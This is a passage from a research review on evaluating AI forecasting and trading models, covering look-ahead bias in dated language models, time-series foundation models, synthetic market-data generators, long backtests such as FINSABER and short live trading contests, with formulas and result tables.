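The 2024 vintages of DatedGPT and PIT did better on both measures, but the two best models had good results without knowledge of later events. ChronoGPT's results provide little evidence about look-ahead bias, because its return effects of zero imply that the models with those effects gave nearly every headline the same label.

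Some of the improvement may come from better language skills. DatedGPT's average score on language tests rose from 39.4 for the 2013 vintage to 41.8 for the 2024 vintage. Yan and colleagues consider this kind of explanation unlikely, because they trained each DatedGPT vintage on a similar amount of text and the unbiased PIT results were stable after 2014.

The paper's headline figure for the bias is much larger, at 26.4 basis points for instruction-tuned DatedGPT. It comes from a regression of returns on the unbiased classification, f, and the difference between the two classifications, b − f:

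return = β₁f + β₂(b − f) + company and date effects.

A positive β₂, which Yan and colleagues treat as evidence of look-ahead bias, can occur without any leakage. The two terms can be rearranged as (β₁ − β₂)f + β₂b, so β₂ is the weight on the 2024 vintage's classification when the regression includes both models' classifications. If two models classify the same headline with independent errors, combining their classifications predicts returns better than using either alone.

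The increase from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points is therefore a better guide to the size of the bias than the 26.4. The researchers could check the regression by replacing the 2024 vintage with one from two years before each headline. Neither model's training data would then include the outcome, so any positive β₂ would have to come from something else.

### Do older vintages predict worse as they age?

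Nobody appears to have tested whether a model's trading signals weaken as the model ages. The unbiased test in *DATEDGPT* always uses a model from the year before the headlines, so every model it tests is fairly new. Its stable results show that a model retrained every year can keep working, but not that a model from 2013 would still work in 2024.

Yan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that language models become outdated. They measured the perplexity of their 2020 base model on company headlines from each quarter and found that it rose steadily after 2020, meaning that later headlines were harder for the model to predict. The models can also invent answers about things newer than their training data. When asked about Claude Code, a product released in February 2025, the 2024 model made up a description.

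A model with higher perplexity may still produce equally good trading signals. "Profit falls" is bad news in any year, and a model can classify it without training data on the company. Headlines about new products, new drugs or a changed interest-rate outlook may be harder to classify. Researchers could test this by having the 2013 vintage of DatedGPT classify headlines from every year from 2014 to 2024 and comparing its results with those of a fresh vintage each year. Both would be free of look-ahead bias, so a growing gap would measure how much the signals worsen as a model ages.

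### Correcting a large model while it answers

Training a model the size of GPT-4o for every past year would be very expensive, and there may not be enough old text to do it. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose adjusting the large model's output with two small models. One learns from text containing the knowledge to remove, and the other from text containing the knowledge to keep. If the large model gives a token probability P, and the small models give it p and q respectively, the adjusted probability is proportional to

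P × (q/p)^α.

When the two small models give a token the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the large model's probability for that token stays the same. If the small model with later knowledge gives the token a higher probability than the other does, the ratio falls below 1 and the method reduces the large model's probability. The setting α controls the size of the correction.

Suppose the large model gives "up" 90% and "down" 10% because it recalls the outcome. The small model with later knowledge gives "up" 80%, and the one without it gives 50%. With α = 1, the adjusted probability of "up" is 69%. With α = 2, it is 36%, so the adjusted forecast is a fall even though the large model recalled a rise. A researcher who doesn't know what the large model would have predicted without its later knowledge has no obvious way to choose α.

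The method needs much less computation than retraining. Running Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version with two 4-billion-parameter helper models takes about 30% more computation per token than running it alone. Merchant and Levy also used simple models that count three-token sequences, which add almost no computation, and got good results on a general test of removing knowledge.

In one financial test, researchers tried to remove from Gemma half of a set of company mergers it had memorised. The model then named the actual merger targets significantly less often, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. In another test, they reduced the influence of airline reports from 2014 to 2016 in favour of reports from 2022 to 2024, and Gemma's choice of airline stocks changed. This second test weakened old knowledge rather than later knowledge, so the method might also help with outdated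 answers.

Neither financial test measured returns in a backtest. The method may also fail to remove information that only the large model memorized. For example, if the small models never learned that Kodak's stock jumped, they will give similar probabilities, and the method will leave the large model's recall of the jump in place. Merchant and Levy found that the method can also fail when the small models tend to answer in a different format. The method also needs the large model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

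### Why estimates of the bias differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Different measures applied to the same comparison of DatedGPT and PIT vintages give very different figures for how much later knowledge improves the results.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned DatedGPT | PIT-4B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Return effect of a one-step change in classification | +39% | +76% |
| Return effect of a one-standard-deviation change | +17% | +10% |
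| Average return of the portfolio | +40% | +58% |
| Sharpe ratio | +14% | +4% |

The 2024 vintages' classifications varied less, probably because the models labeled fewer headlines good or bad. Each such label predicted a larger return, but the portfolios probably held fewer stocks, and their returns were more volatile. The Sharpe ratio therefore rose much less than the average return.

On the one-step measure, the estimate from lookahead propensity is close to DatedGPT's. Llama's average effect of 0.21% is 49% higher than its estimated effect without recall, and the corresponding figure for DatedGPT is 39%. This agreement is encouraging, but Gao, Jiang and Yan worked on both studies, and the two models differ greatly in size.

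Look-ahead bias also depends on how a strategy uses the language model. He and colleagues converted the headlines into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text, rather than asking their models for a judgement about each stock. Each month they fitted a regression to link the embeddings to next-day returns, and the portfolio used the average of all previous months' regressions. ChronoBERT achieved a Sharpe ratio comparable to that of Meta's larger Llama 3.1, and the researchers concluded that look-ahead bias was modest. Kelly and colleagues also found that portfolios built from point-in-time embeddings performed similarly to those from models with later knowledge.

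Embeddings may leak less because nobody asks the model what will happen to the stock. The regression can also make up for a point-in-time model's weaker grasp of language, as He and colleagues point out. But ChronoBERT and Llama 3.1 have different designs, and if ChronoBERT's suits this task better, its advantage could hide some look-ahead bias in Llama's results.

The five trading agents had more opportunity to use memory because GPT-4o is much larger than the point-in-time models, and the agents traded well-known stocks over several months that journalists later described in detail. Their bias could well exceed the 14% increase in DatedGPT's Sharpe ratio, but two half-years are not enough to measure the difference. No point-in-time model of GPT-4o's size appears to exist for comparison. A firm that wants to use a model that large can instead test it on dates after its cutoff, with a second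 model of a different age as a control.

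## Forecasting tests of models trained on price series

A language model can do well in a backtest because it has memorized, for example, that Kodak's stock jumped in July 2020. A model trained only on price series is much less able to do this, because its input is usually a list of numbers with no company name or date. The greater danger is that it applies a pattern learned from one kind of data or market regime to another where the pattern doesn't hold.

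### How a time-series foundation model makes a forecast

A time-series foundation model is a neural network first trained, or "pretrained", on a large collection of series from fields such as weather, energy, retail and transport. A user then gives it a window of past values from a new series, and it forecasts the next values without further training.

Amazon's Chronos works much like a language model. It divides each value in the window by the window's average absolute value and sorts the results into numbered bins, which serve as tokens. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the correct next bin more probable. The model outputs a probability for every bin, and repeated draws from these probabilities give a distribution of possible futures. Google's TimesFM takes in short runs of consecutive values, called patches, and outputs numbers directly.

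The window can include yesterday's prices, so the input can be current even if the weights are years old. Dividing by s also helps Chronos adjust to a more volatile market, because s grows as larger moves enter the window. But its bins only cover values from about −15s to 15s. For a stock with normally distributed returns and a daily volatility of 1%, s is about 0.8%, so Chronos can't forecast a one-day move of more than about 12%.

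### Ready-made models, retrained models and simple benchmarks

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested whether these models can predict the next day's stock returns. They collected daily returns for 94 countries and regions from 1990 to 2023. The main test covers about 18 million forecasts for US stocks from 2001 to 2023.

The researchers ran the public versions of Chronos and TimesFM unchanged, fine-tuned them (trained them further) on stock returns, and trained smaller versions from scratch on stock returns alone. Their main benchmark was CatBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. They retrained CatBoost and the from-scratch models every year, using only data from before the test year.

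They measured fit by

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σr²,

where r is the actual return above the risk-free rate and r̂ is the forecast. Forecasting zero for every stock gives an R² of 0, and a negative R² is worse than that. The researchers also simulated a portfolio that each day bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. The table shows results for models given the past 512 trading days, before trading costs.

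| Model | Training | R² | Direction correct | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | US stock returns | −0.03% | 51.16% | 46.98% | 6.39 |
| Chronos (Large) | Public version | −1.37% | 51.01% | 20.17% | 2.92 |
| Chronos (Large) | Public version, fine-tuned | −1.89% | 50.27% | −0.94% | −0.32 |
| Chronos (Small) | US stock returns, from scratch | −0.59% | 51.36% | 36.84% | 5.42 |
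| TimesFM 2 (500M) | Public version | −2.80% | 49.82% | −1.47% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM 2 (500M) | Public version, fine-tuned | −146.79% | 49.97% | −4.14% | −0.73 |
| TimesFM (20M) | US stock returns, from scratch | −14.75% | 51.12% | 30.12% | 3.61 |

None of these models beat a forecast of zero on squared error. Some still made money in the simulation because a portfolio can profit if the model ranks stocks roughly correctly, even when the predicted returns are far too large. Toto, a public model pretrained on data from computer systems, was an extreme case, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 and an R² of −110.78%.

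Shorter windows gave the clearest evidence that a model was misapplying a pattern. With only five days of returns, the public version of Chronos (Large) had an R² of −46.86%, and its portfolio lost 30.59% a year. Rahimikia and colleagues say this is consistent with the model extending recent moves into the future, whereas daily stock returns tend to reverse. Extending a recent rise may be sensible when forecasting electricity demand, but here it ranked the stocks in largely the wrong order.

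Old training data doesn't explain the gap well. The public models weren't updated during the test, but their pretraining data may overlap the test years, which should have helped them if anything. The researchers also updated the fine-tuned versions every year, and those did worse than the unchanged Chronos at long windows. The researchers fine-tuned with the developers' recommended settings, though, so other settings might work better.

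Investors could not have earned the returns in the table after trading costs. CatBoost's Sharpe ratio was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of companies and 0.16 among the largest quarter, and small stocks are expensive to trade. When the researchers assumed trading costs of 40 basis points, every model they reported had a negative Sharpe ratio. Their results are better evidence of which methods rank stocks well than of whether any of them would be profitable.

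More training data helped some of the foundation models. After training on global returns and monthly company characteristics, TimesFM (20M) reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's 6.39. The gains were comparable when artificial series generated from mathematical curves replaced the company characteristics, so the improvement did not depend on extra financial information. CatBoost did worse when trained on global returns.

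### Does training on later data help?

In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the yearly vintages from that study to measure look-ahead bias in price models. They tested three sizes of Chronos and two of TimesFM, all trained from scratch on financial data, but no language models. The models forecast the average monthly return of the US stock market and 13 foreign markets over the next one, three, six or twelve months.

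For a 2010 forecast, the fair model is the 2009 vintage, trained on data through the end of 2009. The researchers gave the same past returns to the 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2012 vintages and compared their squared errors with the 2009 vintage's. They expressed each difference as a percentage of the squared error from a simple benchmark, the average of all past returns. The fair vintages often beat this benchmark. The smallest Chronos model's squared error was 3.45% lower than the benchmark's for one-month forecasts of the US market and 15.12% lower for six-month forecasts.

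Later data made the forecasts worse in most cases. With models trained on US stocks, the fair vintage beat the average of the three later ones in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast length. An investor using the later vintages would also have done worse, with a median loss equivalent to 1.77 percentage points of risk-free return a year in the US and 2.14 points abroad.

The results depended on the training data. The table shows the median change in accuracy from using the later vintages and, in brackets, the number of combinations that improved.

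| Training data | US market | 13 foreign markets |
|---|---|---|
| US stocks | −5.94 points (2 of 20) | −5.19 points (0 of 20) |
| Global stocks | +1.37 points (12 of 20) | −0.16 points (9 of 20) |
| Global stocks and company characteristics | −3.64 points (7 of 20) | +0.35 points (11 of 20) |

A short calculation shows why a changed forecast usually has to be informative to be an improvement. If the fair model's error is e and a later vintage changes the forecast by D, squared error falls by

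e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D².

The change helps only if it points towards the actual outcome often enough to make up for D². Across the US comparisons, the changes were about 27% as large as the remaining errors. Breaking even required a correlation-like score of 0.137 between the changes and those errors, but the actual score was −0.014. The later vintages therefore show little sign of recalling the outcomes.

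In *DATEDGPT*, by contrast, later language models produced better trading signals from the same headlines, which could trigger recall of events. The price models had about 8 million to 46 million weights and were trained on the daily returns of individual companies, but they were tested on forecasting monthly returns for whole markets. Their training data may never have included the target series. A larger public model trained directly on market indexes could behave differently.

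It is harder to explain why later data made forecasts worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that relationships learned from later periods may be less useful in earlier markets. If so, accuracy should fall gradually, but most of the loss came from the first extra year. Moving from the 2008 to the 2009 vintage for a 2010 forecast improved US accuracy by 0.72 points on average, while moving from the 2009 to the 2010 vintage reduced it by 5.65 points. The pattern was similar in all 13 foreign markets, but these results are not independent evidence because the markets rise and fall together and the models share training data. A few extreme months could strongly influence all of these results.

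The same experiment gives some evidence on how price models perform as they get older. In the US, a vintage one year too old did only 0.72 points worse. The 2000 vintage did a median of 15.10 points worse than a fresh model each year. All the forecasts began in 2001 or later, so none of that loss can come from look-ahead. But the 2000 vintage had only 11 years of training data, so it may have been poor from the start. The 2009 vintage, with 20 years of data, lost a median of only 1.53 points on forecasts after its cutoff.

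### Forecasts of volatility

Volatility is easier to forecast than returns because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, compared nine public foundation models with eight statistical models on 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The main benchmark, Log-HAR, predicts volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month.

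Six of the nine foundation models failed to beat Log-HAR at any forecast length. Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest of them with under a million weights, beat it at one, five and 22 days ahead. Its one-day advantage was 1.6%, worth a few basis points a year, before trading costs, to an investor who wants constant volatility. The worst foundation model's loss was 53.5% higher than Log-HAR's.

Several foundation models did better than Log-HAR on ordinary squared error but worse on QLIKE, a measure that penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily. Brini found that these models forecast lower variance than Log-HAR. In its usual form, QLIKE is

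v/f − ln(v/f) − 1,

where v is the actual variance and f is the forecast. If a model forecasts volatility of 1% and the market delivers 3%, the variance is nine times the forecast and the penalty is 5.80. For the opposite mistake it is only 1.31. A bank that cares mainly about unexpected losses should therefore be wary of a model chosen on squared error alone.

### When volatility triples

Suppose a bank's risk model assumes normally distributed daily returns with an average of zero and a volatility of 1%. Its 99% loss limit, the loss it expects the portfolio to exceed on one day in 100, is 2.33%. If volatility rises to 3% and the model stays the same, the probability of exceeding the limit becomes

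P(loss > 2.33%) = Φ(−2.33/3) = 21.9%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In a year of 250 trading days, the bank would expect about 55 losses beyond the limit instead of two or three. Those losses would also be larger, averaging 4.05% instead of 2.67%. The correct limit would be 6.98%.

Recalculating volatility every day helps, but a long window adapts slowly. If the bank uses the past 252 trading days with equal weights, then after 21 days at the new level its estimate is about 1.29%. The limit rises to 3.00%, but the chance of exceeding it the next day is still 15.8%. A 21-day window would have adjusted fully by then, though its estimates would be much noisier in ordinary times.

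### Generators of synthetic market data

Banks and investment firms also use generative models to create artificial market histories, usually to estimate losses in situations that are too rare in the real record. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025) argues that drawing more artificial data from a small sample can't remove the randomness in that sample. If a firm trains a generator on five calm years, even a million scenarios will contain no information beyond what was in those years.

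Generative models can produce returns that are close to the real market's on common measures of risk. *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Financial Data* (2025) compared artificial S&P 500 returns with real ones on volatility and two measures of losses on bad days, and found only minor differences.

Extreme losses are harder to reproduce, and one reason may be the way these networks produce data. A typical generator starts with normally distributed random numbers and transforms them into returns. To keep training stable, developers limit how much the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If that limit is L, the chance that a generated return lies more than t from the median is at most

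2 exp(−t² / 2L²).

This bound shrinks much faster than the frequency of large losses in real markets. Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026), in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, argue that it applies to all the main kinds of neural generator. They acknowledge that it barely constrains a generator at the loss levels risk managers normally measure, where a moderate L is enough. The bound therefore doesn't show that a neural generator must get a 99% limit wrong.

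Engel and colleagues tested neural generators on artificial returns from a formula that combines ordinary daily moves with sudden jumps. They fitted the formula to S&P 500 data and varied how extreme the returns were. Every generator either understated or exaggerated the extremes, and where it exaggerated them, its results varied more between training runs.

The tests also included plain resampling, which draws days at random from the training period. It has no network to distort the extremes, so it reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly. But if volatility was 1% in the training period and then rises to 3%, its scenarios will understate losses about as badly as the bank's model did in the example of tripled volatility.

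The researchers work at Simudyne, a simulation company, and propose their own method, which allows sudden jumps between outputs. It reproduced the extremes of artificial test data better than the neural generators. But it creates new scenarios by interpolating between past days, so for a given portfolio it can't produce a one-day loss worse than the worst in its training data. In their 21-year backtest it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.70, against 0.40 for the next-best generator. The standard error of that difference is about 0.3 if the two strategies' returns are independent, so the lead could be due to chance.

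The choice of period can matter more than the choice of generator. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) describes a portfolio test that took its bad scenarios from 2006, when no daily loss exceeded 2%, and was then evaluated on 2008. The scenarios, which were not produced by a neural network, severely understated the losses. In *Beyond Monte Carlo* (2024), by contrast, a generator trained on periods that included the pandemic performed well. This suggests that generators can reproduce a crisis in their training data, which is easier than anticipating a new one.

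### Millions of forecasts, few crises

Forecasting tests work well for comparing methods under the conditions in the test period. Using 23 years of daily data, Rahimikia and colleagues showed that the public versions of Chronos and TimesFM ranked US stocks less accurately than CatBoost. Their 18 million forecasts are much weaker evidence of how these methods would compare in the next crisis, because stocks fall together and the US had only three recessions in those years.

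A model that performs acceptably in all three crises could still be one that fails more often than it works. If crises were independent, a model that fails in 63% of them would get through three in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³). Crises also differ from one another, so even this calculation is probably too optimistic.

A long run of good results in ordinary conditions is weak evidence that a model will keep working when markets change. *Deep Weighted Monte Carlo* (2022) describes a neural model of the volatility implied by option prices. The model's error on new data matched its training error for almost a year, then began to rise in mid-March 2020, so a bank reviewing it in February would have found nothing wrong.

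Researchers can also simulate crises. *FinStressTS* (2026) is a set of artificial markets in which they can separately vary how long a regime lasts, how often prices jump and how heavy the tails are. A bank could use these markets to test whether its model fails when volatility triples, but not to estimate how likely volatility is to triple, because the researchers choose how often that happens.

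## Long backtests and live trading across market conditions

Most published tests of language-model trading agents are too short to include both a rising and a falling market. The original test of TradingAgents covered three stocks for three months, and FinMem's covered five stocks for six months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FINSABER, a backtest that runs from 2004 to 2024 and covers more than 100 US stocks, including some that were later delisted. It compares two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, with simple trading rules, statistical forecasts, and buying and holding the same stocks.

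### Survivorship and data-snooping bias

Survivorship bias arises when a backtest includes only companies that did well enough to remain on today's lists. If a researcher in 2024 picks ten famous companies and simulates trading them from 2004, the list will probably include Amazon and leave out Lehman Brothers, so almost any strategy that buys stocks will look good.

The bias can be large even over a single year. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) backtested agents on 56 of today's large US companies. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Nobody in January 2020 could have known which companies would be on the list six years later. FINSABER reduces this bias by choosing stocks each year from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time.

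Data-snooping bias comes from trying many strategies, stocks or periods and reporting only the best result. Suppose 20 independent strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over half a year, each measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so the highest of the 20 would average about 2.6. A researcher who published only that result would seem to have found an excellent strategy. FINSABER limits this bias by selecting stocks with fixed rules, such as taking five at random or the recent winners, and by testing every year in the period.

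Many studies don't report such precautions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested complete trading systems. Only 48 reported controls for survivorship bias, and only 47 reported trading costs.

### FinMem's result on Tesla

FinMem's developers reported that their agent achieved a Sharpe ratio of 2.679 trading Tesla stock from October 6, 2022 to April 10, 2023. Li and colleagues reran the agent on the same stock and dates.

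| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| FinMem, as published | 2.679 | 61.8% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o-mini | 0.927 | 19.9% |
| FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | 0.404 | 5.3% |
| Buying and holding Tesla | −0.342 | −20.5% |

Both reruns still did better than holding Tesla, but neither came close to the published figure. The reruns differed from the original in setup as well as luck. FinMem's 2023 paper is older than GPT-4o, so its developers must have used another model. Li and colleagues also had to choose their own trading costs and risk-free rate because earlier studies left these out. The test period falls before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model's training data may have shown how Tesla's stock moved.

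The choice of model can turn a gain into a loss. On Microsoft stock, FinMem gained 12.8% with GPT-4o and lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini. Half a year of data gives little reason to think either result would last.

Li and colleagues also report that FinMem's result on Microsoft changed from a 23.3% gain to a 22.0% loss in a test that ran two months longer. The second figure comes from a different paper, by FinCon's developers. Microsoft's stock rose over both periods, so differences in how the two teams ran FinMem may matter as much as the extra two months.

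### Twenty years of simulated trading

The table shows FINSABER's results for two ways of choosing stocks. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts a price from its own recent changes.

| Strategy | Random stocks: Sharpe ratio | Random stocks: annual return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 0.315 | 6.7% | 0.384 | 9.9% |
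| ARIMA | 0.255 | 6.9% | 0.542 | 13.3% |
| FinAgent | 0.094 | 4.5% | 0.104 | 14.0% |
| FinMem | −0.253 | −0.1% | 0.025 | 3.6% |

FinAgent had the highest return among recent winners but a low Sharpe ratio. Both figures are averages over individual stocks and years, so a few very large gains can raise the average return without raising the average Sharpe ratio much.

To separate stock-picking skill from market exposure, the researchers fitted

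R − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε,

where R is the strategy's return, R_m the market's and R_f the risk-free rate. Beta (β) measures how strongly the strategy moves with the market, and alpha (α) is the average return that market exposure doesn't explain. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's was 6.57% a year among recent winners, with a p-value of 0.345, so the test can't rule out a useful amount of skill there. FinMem's alpha was negative for both groups of stocks in this analysis, and its trading costs were five to nine times FinAgent's.

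### Were the agents too cautious or too aggressive?

FINSABER classifies a calendar year as a bull market if the S&P 500 rose at least 20% and as a bear market if it fell at least 20%.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio in bull markets | Sharpe ratio in bear markets |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. They also write that FinAgent halved the shortfall of buying and holding in bear markets, but by their own figures it did worse than buying and holding.

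The bear-market result seems to rest on a single year, 2008, and one crisis can't show how an agent generally behaves in falling markets. The other candidate is 2022, but an S&P 500 fund lost only 18.6% that year including dividends, and the index itself fell by just under 20% between the first and last trading days.

We also can't infer from a low Sharpe ratio how much risk an agent took. The agents could only buy a stock or stay out of it, so they could never be more exposed than someone who held it throughout. If they did worse in 2008, the cause was the timing of their trades or their trading costs. The Sharpe ratio here deducts a 3% risk-free return, but the return formula gives idle cash no interest, so an agent that stays mostly in cash gets a negative score too. FinAgent ran with an "aggressive trader" setting, which may not reflect the underlying model's default behavior.

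The evidence that the agents are too cautious in bull markets is mixed. On the random stocks, FinAgent's annual volatility was 26.4%, close to the 27.4% from buying and holding. It was therefore probably invested most of the time, and bad timing explains its low score better than caution does. FinMem's volatility was 21.2%, which is consistent with holding cash for long periods.

Wang measured exposure to stocks directly in a backtest that gave six models from four developers $100,000 of simulated money and let them trade once a week in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The table shows the average share of money in stocks and the range of the models' average returns in runs that hid the companies' names.

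| Period | S&P 500 fund | Range across models | Average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2 to November 11, 2026 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
| 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

These agents were cautious in both rising and falling markets, which cost them money in 2026 and saved them money in 2022. They adapted badly in the pandemic crash. On February 19, 2020, when the market peaked, they had 69% of their money in stocks. By the low on March 23 they had cut this to 14%, and at the end of June, after most of the recovery, it was still only 42%.

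Neither Wang's test nor FINSABER's found evidence of skill, even though Wang's models are newer and managed whole portfolios instead of single stocks. None of Wang's 91 runs had a significant alpha after accounting for exposure to the market, company size, growth stocks and recent winners. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

### Would leakage only have helped the agents?

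The training data for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may cover most of FINSABER's test period. Li and colleagues argue that this look-ahead bias could only have helped the agents, and so strengthens the finding that the agents did worse than simple strategies.

The argument is reasonable for average returns, but it depends on memory being helpful. In Glasserman and Lin's test with news headlines, knowledge of the companies seemed to hurt GPT-3.5's predictions. FINSABER's agents might therefore do slightly better on unfamiliar data, but the effect would have to be large for them to match buying and holding.

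The argument doesn't work for comparing market regimes. Journalists and economists have written far more about the 2008 crash than about most ordinary years, so leakage may be greater in the one year that represents bear markets. An agent that did badly in 2008 despite this leakage might do even worse in a new crash.

In a recall test covering the falling market of 2022, Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods, without supplying any data. Luna got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. Yet none of its 2022 runs had a significant alpha, even when it could see the company names. But a single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so memory could have added several percentage points to returns without producing a significant alpha.

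### Live tests in 2025 and 2026

In a live test, the outcomes haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised them. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) streamed prices and news to models that traded US stocks and contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that even leading models lost money in DeepFund, an earlier live test of fund management. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another live contest, in which each agent received $10,000 of simulated money to trade US stocks every hour from November 19, 2025. The paper found that models could explain financial concepts well and still struggle to trade profitably.

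Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* describes the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1 in which six AI models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money for 17 days from October 18, 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22.3%, DeepSeek made a small profit, and the other four lost heavily. OpenAI's GPT-5 came last, losing more than 62% according to Jiemian, or about 59% based on the final balance of $4,126 reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

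The ranking was very different in the next season, which lasted two weeks and ended in early December. ForkLog reports that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% across four competitions, and GPT-5.1 came second. Their predecessors had finished fifth and last. The new versions may have traded better, but two short contests would often produce different winners by luck alone.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) describes Agent Market Arena, in which several agent designs traded live for two months using five language models. Changing the design affected results more than changing the model. The study presents the results as evidence of "genuine reasoning ability", but we can't tell from two months of profits whether they came from reasoning or a favourable market.

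Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on two much larger groups of agents. The researchers work for the company that ran both platforms, though their results are unfavorable to it. On DX Terminal Pro, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and one Qwen model traded 12 highly speculative tokens for them. The median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and only 16.2% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so frequent trading was enough to cause large losses.

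The second platform, DXAP, had 500 to 599 agents, most of them trading with $10,000 of simulated money at live prices. They traded perpetual futures, which track an asset's price and let traders take positions larger than their deposits. Over four days in August 2026, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human traders on the exchange that supplied DXAP's prices. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so successful traders may have been overrepresented. But the simulation left out some trading costs, which favoured the agents.

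| Test | Length | Traders | Comparison | Result | Standard error of one trader's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 17 days | Six models, $10,000 each | One another | From a 22% gain to a loss of about 60% | 4.6 |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | 2 weeks | Newer models | One another | Winner up 12% on average | 5.1 |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | 3,505 accounts using one model | Starting value | Median account lost 51% | 4.2 |
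| DXAP | 69 days | 500–599 agents, mostly simulated money | Human traders | 41% of trades profitable, against 50% | 2.3 |
| Agent Market Arena | 2 months | Several designs, five models | One another | Design mattered more than model | 2.4 |

The last column uses the same 1/√T approximation, with T in years. An excellent strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about four years of returns for that ratio to be two standard errors above zero, and one with a ratio of 0.5 would need 16 years. None of these tests is long enough to identify a skilled trader. Wang found that changing only the random seed made two runs of the same model over the same period differ by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

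A live test is also hard to extend or repeat. Nobody can rerun LiveTradeBench's 50 live days for a newer model. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) points out that tests limited to dates after the training cutoff cover a shorter period with each new model release. By the time a model has traded for four years, its developer will probably have replaced it several times.

Researchers can learn how trading agents behave much sooner than they can learn how skilled the agents are. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 completed DXAP trades into six groups by market volatility over the previous day. Median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money backing it, was 5 in every group. The median return fell from −0.11% in the calmest group to −0.98% in the most volatile, and the share of positions that the system closed because losses had used up the deposit rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. Users could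 set the agents' risk level, which strongly affected leverage, so the fault lay partly in the platform's design. A rule that cut leverage as volatility rose would address this without a better model.

### A ten-month test with positive results

The most encouraging live evidence comes from *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity scored every stock in Spain's Ibex 35 index. A simulated portfolio bought the five highest-scoring stocks and shorted the five lowest-scoring.

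| How the researchers got the scores | Average monthly return above the index | Stocks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions on what to calculate | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed instructions, then human correction | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The simple question produced no significant advantage. With detailed instructions, Gemini and Perplexity beat the index, and the paper reports both results as significant at the 1% level. Gemini's result is significant with or without a correction for correlation between months, but Perplexity's depends on that correction. Perplexity's average monthly excess return was 0.70 times the standard deviation, which over ten months gives an ordinary t-statistic of 2.2, just short of the 2.26 needed at the 5% level. The paper reports 3.1 after the correction, which is unreliable with so few observations.

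The results with human correction are harder to interpret. The simulated trades took place on the first trading day of each month, but the reviewers sometimes finished correcting the scores after that day. They were supposed to use only earlier information, but they could have seen how prices moved afterward. Correction raised returns but not the share of stocks classified correctly, which could be the result of a few lucky or informed changes to the highest and lowest scores.

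The comparison with the index is also hard to interpret. A portfolio that buys five stocks and shorts five others has little overall exposure to the market, so its difference from the index depends partly on whether the market rose or fell. The paper doesn't deduct trading or short-selling costs. The researchers urge caution because they have only ten monthly observations.

The record of the chatbots' errors may be more useful than the returns. Although the chatbots could search the web, they sometimes used old or invented figures. One answer combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, and another used a closing price that did not exist. These errors became less common as the models improved, but they had not disappeared by January 2026.

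### How a profitable signal wears out

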